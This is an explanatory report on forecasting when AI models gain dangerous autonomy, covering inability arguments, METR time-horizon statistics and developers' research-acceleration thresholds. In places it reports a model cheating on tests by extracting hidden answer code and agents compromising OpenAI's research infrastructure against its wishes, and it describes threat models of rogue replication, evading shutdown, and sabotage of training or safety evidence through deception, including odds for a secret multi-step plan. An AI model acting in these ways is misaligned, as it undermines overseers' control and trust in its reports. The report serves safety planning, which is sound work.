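# Quantifying uncertainty in forecasts of when dangerous AI autonomy emerges

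## What is being forecast, and why the spread matters

Dangerous autonomy is the ability of an AI system to carry out, without human help, long projects that could cause severe harm. For example, a model might copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control, get the money to stay there, and evade attempts to shut it down. Or it might take over an AI company's research and speed it up until no one could supervise it. Forecasts of when models will be able to do such things differ by years. Developers have a direct stake in the answer, because for years they have justified releasing their models by arguing that a model unable to do dangerous things must be safe to release (summarised in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*).

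Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set out this reasoning in full in *Safety Cases*. They call it the "inability argument", the claim that a model is safe because it could not cause the harm in question even if it tried. They compare the model to a robber who might steal a diamond. One reason not to worry is that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, and this reason doesn't depend on locks, guards or the infant's character.

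To show that a model is an infant in this sense, a developer starts with a red team, a group who play the attacker. The team lists the ways the model might cause the harm if it had no restrictions. Testing these directly would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are harmless and easy enough that a model that fails them could not carry out the real strategies either. For the strategy of surviving and making money on the internet, Clymer and colleagues suggest opening an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The choice of such an easy task suggests how far off the danger looked in early 2024. The developer then trains the model on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks, in case it has an ability that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out. If the model still fails, the developer has most of an argument, but must also show that the training would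 have revealed the ability, that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers.

An inability argument holds only while the model stays incapable, so it is time-limited. Clymer and colleagues rate these arguments as strong in the confidence they can give but weak in how far they extend to more powerful systems. A model able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) similarly predicts that future systems will likely exceed whatever threshold an inability argument about manipulation depends on.

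The argument can also lapse without a new model, because developers and users keep improving the scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to work in steps. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists, among the open objections to a worked example, the possibility that tools and accumulated context might supply an ability that the tested model lacked. One way to deal with this is to build an allowance into the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. The sample case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) allows for one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, plus a set amount of further training. Once progress uses up that allowance, the developer must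 prepare a new case.

### Measuring ability in hours

A buffer requires a scale for measuring how far a model is from danger. The most widely used is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of frontier models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human takes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which led on METR's software tasks in January 2026. Its 50% time horizon was about five hours, meaning that it succeeded around half the time at tasks that would take a human engineer that long. METR gets this figure by fitting a curve of success rates against human working times.

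A five-hour time horizon refers to how long a task takes a human, not how long the model can run unattended. A model that succeeds at such a task usually finishes several times faster. A long run of small jobs does not count as a long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could share them out.

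The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is also an average across tasks, so a model with a five-hour horizon may always solve some five-hour tasks and never solve others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human in the comparison is a skilled outsider new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do an experienced employee's day of work.

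### An argument with six months to run

In November 2025 METR used the time horizon to argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and whatever OpenAI might build in the following six months, would be unable to cause two harms. These were speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold and "rogue replication", in which a model acquires and defends the resources to operate independently of humans.

The model's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR combined high estimates of that horizon and of how quickly OpenAI's models had been improving, and arrived at a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most other ways of projecting the trend would stay below 20 hours. It then argued that 20 hours was not enough for either harm. A tenfold speed-up would need almost complete automation, because reviewing and correcting a machine's code often takes more than a tenth of the time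 needed to write it. Rogue replication would need great reliability against people trying to stop it, and agents that did well on hour-long coding tests were still making catastrophic errors when asked to stock a vending machine.

METR acknowledged several ways its argument could fail. A new algorithm or an unusually large increase in computing power could push progress above the trend. The argument also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities. If the measured horizon had been well above 20 hours, the argument would have lost its numerical step.

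Cotra reports that by early March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a statistical range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR treated none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. An inability argument can therefore fail well before anyone shows that a model has the dangerous ability, because the tests can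 no longer rule it out.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI assistance doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, described the model as far from replacing the company's researchers and reported no sustained doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company announced in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. One day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not. The conclusions differed because, according to the filing, Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build. The decision therefore depended on a forecast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models had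 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning line.

A developer that loses its inability argument can try to show that its safeguards would stop a capable model, or that the model would not misbehave even if it could. Neither argument is ready to use. Clymer and colleagues described sixteen kinds of safety argument and gave none of them full marks on all three of practicality, strength and reach. They expected that strong arguments for very capable systems would need new research. Many months may pass between deciding to start on a safeguard and being able to rely on it. Developers therefore need to forecast when they will lose the inability argument, and a single best guess is not much use for this.

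### Reading a distribution of dates

In a made-up example, Developer A asks its forecasters in December 2026 when its models will reach some well-defined form of dangerous autonomy. They answer with a probability distribution over dates. The 5th percentile is August 2027, which means they see a 5% chance of the event happening by then. The median, or 50th percentile, is December 2029, so they think the event is as likely to happen before that month as after it. The 95th percentile is February 2040.

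In this example, the forecasters put only about 15% probability on the twelve months centred on their median, December 2029, so the median should not be read as the date when the event will happen. Their 90% credible interval, the range they believe contains the true date with 90% probability, runs from August 2027 to February 2040.

A confidence interval is a range produced by a statistical procedure that would cover the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. It is easy to confuse with a forecast range because both are given as two numbers and a percentage. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's software calculates the interval by redrawing the set of test tasks at random many times and recalculating the horizon each time. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty about the horizon due to which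 tasks happened to be in the test. It does not account for the chance that the tests are a poor guide to real work, or that progress will speed up next year.

A forecaster has to use judgement to account for those possibilities. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest software horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 60% credible interval of 15 to 40 hours (the 20th to 80th percentiles). By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. A credible interval is only as good as the judgement behind it, while a confidence interval can be computed correctly and still leave out most of what could go wrong. For example, METR's worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes was the 97.5th percentile of a calculation that assumed no break in the trend, so it does not imply 97.5% certainty about the future.

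Now add Developer B, whose forecasters have the same median and a narrower spread.

| Percentile | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5th | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| 25th | August 2028 | April 2029 |
| 50th (median) | December 2029 | December 2029 |
| 75th | June 2032 | October 2030 |
| 95th | February 2040 | April 2032 |

(Both distributions are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Its standard deviation is 0.9 for A and 0.35 for B.)

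Suppose each company needs twelve months to prepare the safeguards that will replace its inability argument. If both start today, they will be ready in December 2027. The risk that the event comes first is about one in nine for Developer A and about one in a thousand for Developer B. The companies therefore need different advice, although their medians alone would suggest the same advice for both. B could spend the next eight months improving its measurements before starting and still be ready by the 5th percentile of its forecast. A would miss its 5th percentile by four months even if it started today, so it also needs an interim measure, such as a cruder safeguard that is ready sooner or a delay to its next model.

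Developer A's long late tail does not make up for this. If the event comes in 2040, A will have wasted money by paying for safeguards years too early, but it can survive that. A will have a dangerous model and no argument that it is safe if the event comes in autumn 2027.

B's eight months of slack come entirely from its confidence, and they are real only if B has evidence that A lacks. But a company that wants more time has an incentive to narrow its range even without such evidence.

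In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise planners not to optimise around point estimates and to prepare for short timelines among other contingencies. They attribute the disagreement over dates partly to people forecasting different things. In one large survey of AI researchers, for example, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. But people with similar training looking at the same data still reach very different conclusions, so agreeing on a definition will not remove the spread.

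The forecaster must first define the event, because every later step depends on that definition. The forecaster then measures how capable present models are, with a range of error, and extrapolates to a date. That date needs correcting because models are better at some kinds of work than others, tests are easier than real projects, and the pace of progress may change. Combining the estimates and corrections gives one distribution of dates, which the forecaster can check against how earlier forecasts turned out. A developer can plan only once it has this distribution, by subtracting the time it needs to prepare safeguards from the early end of the range.

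## Defining the event: which threshold counts as dangerous autonomy

People who agree on every fact about AI can still give dates far apart if they have different events in mind. METR's argument about OpenAI's models in November 2025 concerned a more than tenfold speed-up of AI researchers. Anthropic has a threshold at double the usual rate of AI progress, and OpenAI has one at five times. Suppose three forecasters all expect AI to double the speed of research in January 2027, and all expect the speed-up to double again every eight months. If each has a different one of these thresholds in mind, they will answer January 2027, November 2027 and July 2028. The eighteen months between the earliest and latest answers come entirely from the choice of threshold. (This treats all three as measures of the same speed, which isn't quite right. METR was concerned with how fast researchers work, and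 the two companies with how fast AI improves.)

### The thresholds in use

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic will count the threshold as met if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also count the threshold as met if AI capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, at double the normal rate.

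To meet the pace test, the rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

Because progress compounds, doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of nine times. At double the rate, the gain would be 81 times. Making every researcher twice as productive might not double the rate of progress, since doubling what goes into research doesn't necessarily double what comes out.

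The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI that improves AI. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The "Critical" level corresponds to full automation. OpenAI also has two research goals, which don't by themselves trigger safeguards. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

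The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also distinguishes the speed of AI development from the automation of the human work involved.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses milestones that aren't part of any company's policy. The earliest is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two later ones, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

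| Threshold | What must be true | Describes | Observed or expected | Who judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: substitution test | Models "able to fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", within a factor of five on cost | Models | Present ability | Anthropic, with outside review |
| Anthropic: pace test | "we observe or expect double the rate of progress", plausibly due in large part to automation | Pace of progress | Either | Anthropic, with outside review |
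| OpenAI: High | Help equal to a strong mid-career engineer for every researcher, against a 2024 baseline | A model's effect on staff | Present ability | OpenAI's leadership, with internal advice |
| OpenAI: Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A model or the pace | Present ability or observed pace | OpenAI's leadership, with internal advice |
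| OpenAI: research intern | A system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | A system | Observed; declared met in September 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | A system that "can work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment" | A system | Goal for March 2028 | OpenAI |
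| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Use of AI has pushed AI progress substantially above historical rates | Pace of progress | Observed | Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind: automation | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | A model | Present ability | Google DeepMind |
| AI Futures Project: Automated Coder | AI could replace an AI company's entire coding staff | AI systems | Hypothetical choice | Nobody appointed |
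| Lifland and colleagues: SAR | A company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have the world's best human team with no AI | AI systems | Hypothetical choice | Nobody appointed |
| Lifland and colleagues: Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | AI systems | Present ability | Nobody appointed |

Even similar thresholds differ in ways that could move a date by months. Anthropic's substitution test and SAR both involve replacing researchers, but Anthropic compares its models with its own staff, while SAR requires them to beat the best team in the world. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially". OpenAI measures speed against 2024, so faster progress since then brings its fivefold threshold closer whatever the cause, but the cause matters under Anthropic's pace test. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system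 card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that in April 2026 Anthropic found the model's capabilities above the previous trend. Anthropic attributed the gain to human research, so the threshold did not apply.

The amount of human help allowed varies too. OpenAI's intern and its future researcher both work under people, so neither would show dangerous autonomy. The intern goal also doesn't specify how much direction is too much. OpenAI found that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully for its researchers had needed at least one human intervention. It published no success rate that an intern must reach. In July, Noam Brown, one of its senior researchers, had used a different test. He would choose the model GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. A manager could reasonably prefer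 the model because it is fast and cheap, well before it could handle a project lasting several days.

SAR is defined precisely by what a company would prefer, but no company is likely to run the experiment that would reveal this preference. Someone would have to infer it from the amount and quality of the AI's work. The milestone is still useful for modelling, but two careful people could disagree about whether the same company had reached it.

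Companies also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic (2026) explains in its policy changelog that in March 2025 it split its research threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and one for dramatically speeding up progress. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The new version described a doubling of the pace of progress as compressing two years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into one year, and readers pointed out that this could refer to either researchers' productivity or models' capabilities. Anthropic settled on capabilities in April. If a forecaster predicted in January 2026 when Anthropic's entry-level research threshold would be met, the prediction was about a threshold that the company dropped the following month. A forecast that uses a company's threshold should therefore name the version.

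### How Anthropic met its threshold with a model that did not

In November 2026, Anthropic declared the research threshold met, one day after concluding in a system card that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. The threshold's wording explains how Anthropic could reach both conclusions.

Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold had been a close question for months. In August, the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its progress, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Even so, according to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not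 crossed the threshold by mid-July. No one can measure AI progress to within 2%, so researchers with an estimate of 1.97 still have to judge whether it has been crossed.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. As Zinner recounts, Anthropic warned in its first filing, on October 26, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amended filing on November 2, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three days later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress was running at about twice its earlier rate. In its November 10 filing, Anthropic declared the threshold met and removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

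The two November judgements are compatible because they concern different tests. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff, which addresses the substitution test. Anthropic had reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5. The pace test concerns how fast models improve, which nobody can measure by examining one model. A company could pass it with a series of models that each fall well short of replacing anyone, as long as each arrives sooner or improves more than the old trend implies.

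Anthropic also did not need to have observed the doubling, because the words "or expect" in the policy allow it to decide based on a forecast. That wording makes sense because, as Zinner points out, the research behind benchmark scores is already over by the time the scores show faster progress. A company that waits for the scores will start its safeguards late.

The policy does not state how soon the doubling must come, or how confident Anthropic must be. Someone who gives a 60% chance of a doubling within three months "expects" it, and so does someone who is nearly certain of one by 2030. Under a loose enough reading, a company that believes in automated research could have declared this threshold met years ago. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. Outsiders can't easily work this out, because METR had to leave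 some material out of its assessment, including forecasts about future models.

Others disagreed with the company from the opposite direction. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites METR's estimate in objecting to the system card's judgement. Anthropic could answer that the card was about one model, but readers could reasonably expect the same answer whenever the same threshold is named.

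Suppose someone had predicted in January that Anthropic would reach its "dramatic acceleration" threshold by the end of 2026. If the threshold meant an official declaration, the prediction came true on November 10. If it meant an observed doubling, Cotra would probably count the prediction as correct, but Anthropic has not confirmed the doubling. If it meant models that could replace the research staff, the prediction was wrong by Anthropic's account, at least as of November. A forecaster should choose one of these meanings in advance.

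The declaration is the easiest event to check because it has a date and a document, but it also depends most on the company's own choices, including its lawyers' view of what investors need to know. An observed change in pace or a demonstrated ability is a better event for forecasting what AI can do, though harder to verify.

### Speeding up research is different from defying the developer

None of these research thresholds settles whether a model could cause harm that its developer is trying to prevent. Anthropic has a separate threshold for that, which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. A system crosses this threshold when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic's main near-term concern is that AI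 used inside AI companies might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Google DeepMind's framework also deals separately with models that could undermine human control.

The two kinds of ability have already appeared separately. *Section 2* records that in April 2026 Anthropic applied the sabotage threshold to Claude Mythos Preview but found that the research threshold did not apply. It declared the research threshold met seven months later. Events at OpenAI followed a similar order. On July 20, after discovering that agents acting against its wishes had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system. The compromise fell far short of severe harm, but it happened before OpenAI announced its automated research intern in September.

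One reason for the difference is that mistakes in research can often be fixed, while a single mistake can expose a secret plan. Suppose a model gets each step of its work right 98% of the time. Given a hundred separate one-step research tasks, it will succeed at about 98, and its developer can have it redo the others. If it instead carries out a secret plan with a hundred steps, where any mistake will expose it, its chance of finishing is 0.98^100, or about 13%, assuming mistakes are independent. Raising the success rate to 99.9% per step would barely change the research results but would raise the plan's chance of success to about 90%.

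This suggests that research ability should come first, and it may come before the ability to carry out long projects such as rogue replication. OpenAI's figures show that agents can do a lot of research without much independence. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 standard workdays of work for every day worked by a human in its research organisation, but high-level planning was still only a tiny part of their output. People chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Thousands of such agents could speed up a company considerably, even if none could keep a secret project going for a day.

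Sabotage could come earlier because it need not be a long project. A model that already reviews code or prepares training data might do serious damage with one well-placed change. It needs the ability to avoid notice and access, which its developer controls. A company can therefore move a model closer to the sabotage threshold without further training by giving it more permissions and checking less of its work. Anyone forecasting sabotage has to predict both how capable models will be and how companies will use them.

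A doubling in the pace of research does not by itself refute the argument that a model is unable to cause a particular harm. For example, a superb research assistant might still be unable to copy itself to outside computers. Research ability is the dangerous ability if the harm is a takeover of the company's research that leaves no one able to supervise it, but that takeover would require a much higher level of ability than Anthropic's pace test does.

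A faster pace of progress weakens inability arguments indirectly. If a developer has allowed for one year of progress at the old rate, doubling the rate shortens that margin to six months. The evidence may also get worse. Anthropic warns that once AI reaches Anthropic's research threshold, AI systems might be doing much of the work behind risk assessments and might be good enough at deception to corrupt it. A developer would then have to consider whether the model had influenced a test that showed inability.

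Anthropic expects that a company's first safety case after its model crosses the sabotage threshold may be fairly simple and still rest heavily on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the company will probably need to add monitoring, limits on access and evidence that the model does not tend to deceive. The inability argument stops working for this harm when tests can no longer show that the model would fail at irreversible sabotage, which generally means sabotage that nobody notices.

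Anthropic faced this difficulty before it separated the two thresholds. Under its older policy, a model that crossed the lower research threshold would have required a written case on the risks of the model pursuing its own goals, so research ability served as a proxy for danger. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It had already promised sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it wrote one for Opus 4.6 even though the policy didn't yet require it.

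Forecasts should estimate when a model could first complete a specified harmful project despite its developer's efforts to stop it. Faster AI research matters mainly because it brings that date closer. A developer worried about both rogue replication and sabotage needs a separate date for each, and should plan around whichever could come first.

### A checklist for a forecastable definition

Suppose Developer A, from the earlier made-up example, wants to forecast rogue replication. The question "When could our models survive on their own?" is too vague, because two people could watch the same model and disagree about whether it could. The company needs to settle five things before it forecasts a date.

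1. What evidence will count? The forecast needs something that people can observe, unlike a hypothetical choice between two teams of researchers. Developer A could build a closed copy of part of the internet. A model would have to set itself up on rented computers there, earn enough to pay for them, and keep running for 30 days while a team of defenders tried to shut it down. The test has to be about as hard as the real thing, or the company will be forecasting success at an exercise.

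2. How reliable must the model be? A manager deciding whether to hand over a job might want 80% or more. An inability argument breaks down at a much lower rate, because even a 1% chance of success matters when a model can try many times. A hundred independent attempts at 1% each give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Low rates are expensive to rule out. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, Developer A would need 59 independent trials without a success. For 1% it would need 299.

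3. How much may it cost? Anthropic's substitution test allows a factor of five, and Google DeepMind requires roughly comparable cost. Without any limit, a model could pass by spending a fortune on computing power. For harm against the developer's wishes, the sensible limit is what the model could obtain by itself, which may be far less than a company would willingly spend on research.

4. What help may humans give? Developer A should count every hint, correction and restart after the test begins, and decide in advance that any of them makes the attempt a failure. It should allow good tools and instructions prepared beforehand, since a model in use might already have them.

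5. Who decides, and what can they see? Outside reviewers have already disagreed with Anthropic about its own evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the report of February 2026, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Reviewers also work under different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For its later work on acceleration, METR saw much more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in choosing the company's board, has had the power to approve the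 reviewers. A forecaster should name the judge and require a published verdict by a set date, including what happens if the judge can't tell.

Developer A might then define its event as the first date on which one of its models can pass the 30-day test in at least 5% of attempts, with no human help after the start and no money beyond a small opening balance. An outside panel that can see every attempt in full would judge whether the model had met this threshold. The company might still have chosen the wrong test or percentage, but its forecasters would be giving dates for the same event, and in a few years someone could check whether they were right.

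## Measuring present models, with an error range

Once Developer A has defined its event, it needs to know how far its present models are from it. The 30-day survival test won't help much yet. If every model fails within an hour, the company learns that none of them can pass today, but not how quickly they are getting closer. A time horizon is more useful because it puts weak and strong models on the same scale. But it is a statistical estimate, and METR's published range covers only some of the ways it could be wrong.

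### From attempts to a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires software engineers, machine learning engineers and security specialists, who average about five years of experience, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians, puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task.

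METR estimates how long a task takes a human by discarding the failed attempts and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. For two attempts, this means multiplying the times and taking the square root. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human time, so it relies on an expert's estimate.

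METR's measurements for most of 2026 use 228 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest just under 30 hours. METR first tries a new model on a separate practice set, to choose suitable tools and fix failures unrelated to ability. The model then attempts each real task six to eight times. A program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating.

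METR summarises the results with a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks towards near-certain failure on very long ones. For a task that takes a human time t, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. The number β (beta) controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. For each model separately, METR's software finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

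Rearranging the formula gives the time horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the term in the first brackets equals 1/4. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which imply a β of about 0.6. On the same curve, the model has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task.

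Developer A's threshold is a success rate of only 5%. For Opus 4.6, the formula gives a 5% horizon of more than 1,600 hours, or about 40 working weeks. That figure is unreliable because METR has no task longer than 30 hours. But a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model will fail at every task longer than 12 hours.

METR calculates its confidence intervals with the bootstrap, a method that redraws the tasks at random and recalculates the horizon each time. The software draws task families first, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It puts each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The 95% confidence interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Reproducing METR's full analysis takes about 300,000 curve fits, mostly for the bootstrap.

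The software draws whole families because tasks in the same family resemble each other, so ten tasks from one family are weaker evidence than ten unrelated tasks. Repeated attempts at the same task also resemble each other. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. Eight attempts at one task are therefore much weaker evidence than eight separate tests. For the same reason, Developer A should vary the conditions across its 59 trials instead of repeating the same trial 59 times.

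### Running out of hard tasks

For most models, METR's intervals have extended about a factor of two in each direction, but they became much wider when models started to solve most of the longest tasks.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper limit as a multiple of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (original version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1h46m | 1.8 |
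| o3 | 2h1m | 1h14m to 3h21m | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3h34m | 1h57m to 8h | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5h20m | 2h50m to 12h9m | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

(The first five rows come from METR's early 2026 revision of its tasks and predate a small statistical correction discussed below. The last comes from Cotra.)

METR's earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, based on an older set of 170 tasks, was 4 hours 49 minutes. The upper limit of its interval was 20 hours 25 minutes, more than four times the estimate. The revision increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper limit to 2.3 times the estimate. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its interval was wider than before.

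Estimating the task length at which success drops below 50% requires failures, and Opus 4.6 had few. Cotra reports that, of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a human more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Some of the bootstrap's random draws will leave out most of the tasks that the model failed. In those draws, success has hardly started to fall even on the longest tasks, so the fitted curve crosses 50% at a length far beyond any real task. The lower limit is more stable because there are plenty of shorter tasks to constrain it.

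In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published results from a new set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new set includes far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

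METR has few long tasks because they are expensive. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that the team had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars. The work had already cost METR more than $150,000.

Small numbers of tasks affected the results even before models reached the longest tasks. shash42 (2025) pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that only 14 tasks in the original set took between one and four hours, the range that frontier models passed through in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. There were only about six of these longer tasks, and most were cybersecurity puzzles, so weakness in that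 one subject could have lowered the horizon.

### Errors outside the interval

The bootstrap treats the shape of the curve and the human times as fixed. In March 2026 METR published Alexander Barry's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which estimates how much these choices affect the results. It focuses on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model at the time and was therefore the most sensitive to them.

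The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. The fitting method penalises these failures heavily, counting a failure at a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% ten times as much as one at a task with a predicted rate of 50%. This penalty makes the fitted curve flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. By the formula above, the same change reduces its 5% horizon from more than 1,600 hours to around 200.

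METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time and checked how well each method predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted them best, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours instead of twelve.

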